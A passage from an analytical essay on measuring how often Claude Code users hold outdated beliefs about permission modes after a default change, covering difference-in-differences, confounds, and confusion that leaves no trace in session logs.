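A change of default creates many outdated beliefs at once, so it offers a natural test of the signs. In September 2026, Claude Code sessions started in auto on some plans and in Manual for Enterprise customers, so a researcher could compare the two groups:

$$\text{effect}=(p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}})_{\text{default changed}}-(p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}})_{\text{default unchanged}}.$$

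Here $p$ is the corrected share of confused sessions. Subtracting the second group's change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new model that makes more mistakes.

The biggest confound is that the signs of confusion may differ in accuracy between the two modes. An auto session contains many more unprompted edits than a Manual one, so users have many more chances to interrupt just after one. Suppose the true rate of confusion stays at 2% and the sensitivity at 70%, but the specificity falls from 95% to 92%. The share of flagged sessions then rises from 6.3% to 9.2%. Researchers would have to question users in both periods and estimate the accuracy of the signs separately for each.

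Enterprise customers differ from individual subscribers in their work, their training and the rules their administrators set. Anthropic's announcement and the one-time notice in the terminal may have made users unusually alert to the mode just when researchers would be looking for confusion. People who install new versions early may be better informed than those who wait. Some sessions didn't change because the user had chosen a mode explicitly or auto was unavailable. The researcher should therefore group sessions by starting mode as well as by date.

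The pattern over time can help separate confusion from the effects of auto mode itself. An outdated belief should fade as a user spends more sessions under the new default, so if interruptions after unprompted edits rise and stay high for months, people probably dislike some of the edits. Users who joined after the change are also a useful comparison, because they never used the old default. If long-standing users show more signs of confusion than newcomers in the first week and the gap then closes, outdated beliefs are a good explanation, though newcomers have misunderstandings of their own.

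### Confusion that leaves no trace

Some false beliefs never affect what the user does. A user may believe that a session is in Manual when it is in auto, ask for an explanation of some code, read the answer and close the terminal. The agent only read files, which needs no prompt in either mode, so the log would be the same if the user had been right.

The same is true of someone who thinks plan mode blocks edits in a session where bypass is available, as long as the model follows its instructions. In the notation of the model,

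$$P(y\mid \text{user is wrong})=P(y\mid \text{user is right}),$$

so the estimate after reading the whole log is the same as before reading it. Better coders or a larger model wouldn't help, because the log doesn't contain the information.

These cases can also make the correction for false alarms inaccurate. Suppose half of all confusion leaves no trace in the log and the program catches 70% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is then 35%. A researcher who had checked the program only against confusions visible in the log would assume 70% and estimate that users are confused in 0.9% of sessions, when the true figure is 2%. Asking users about their beliefs in randomly chosen, uneventful sessions would reveal the difference.
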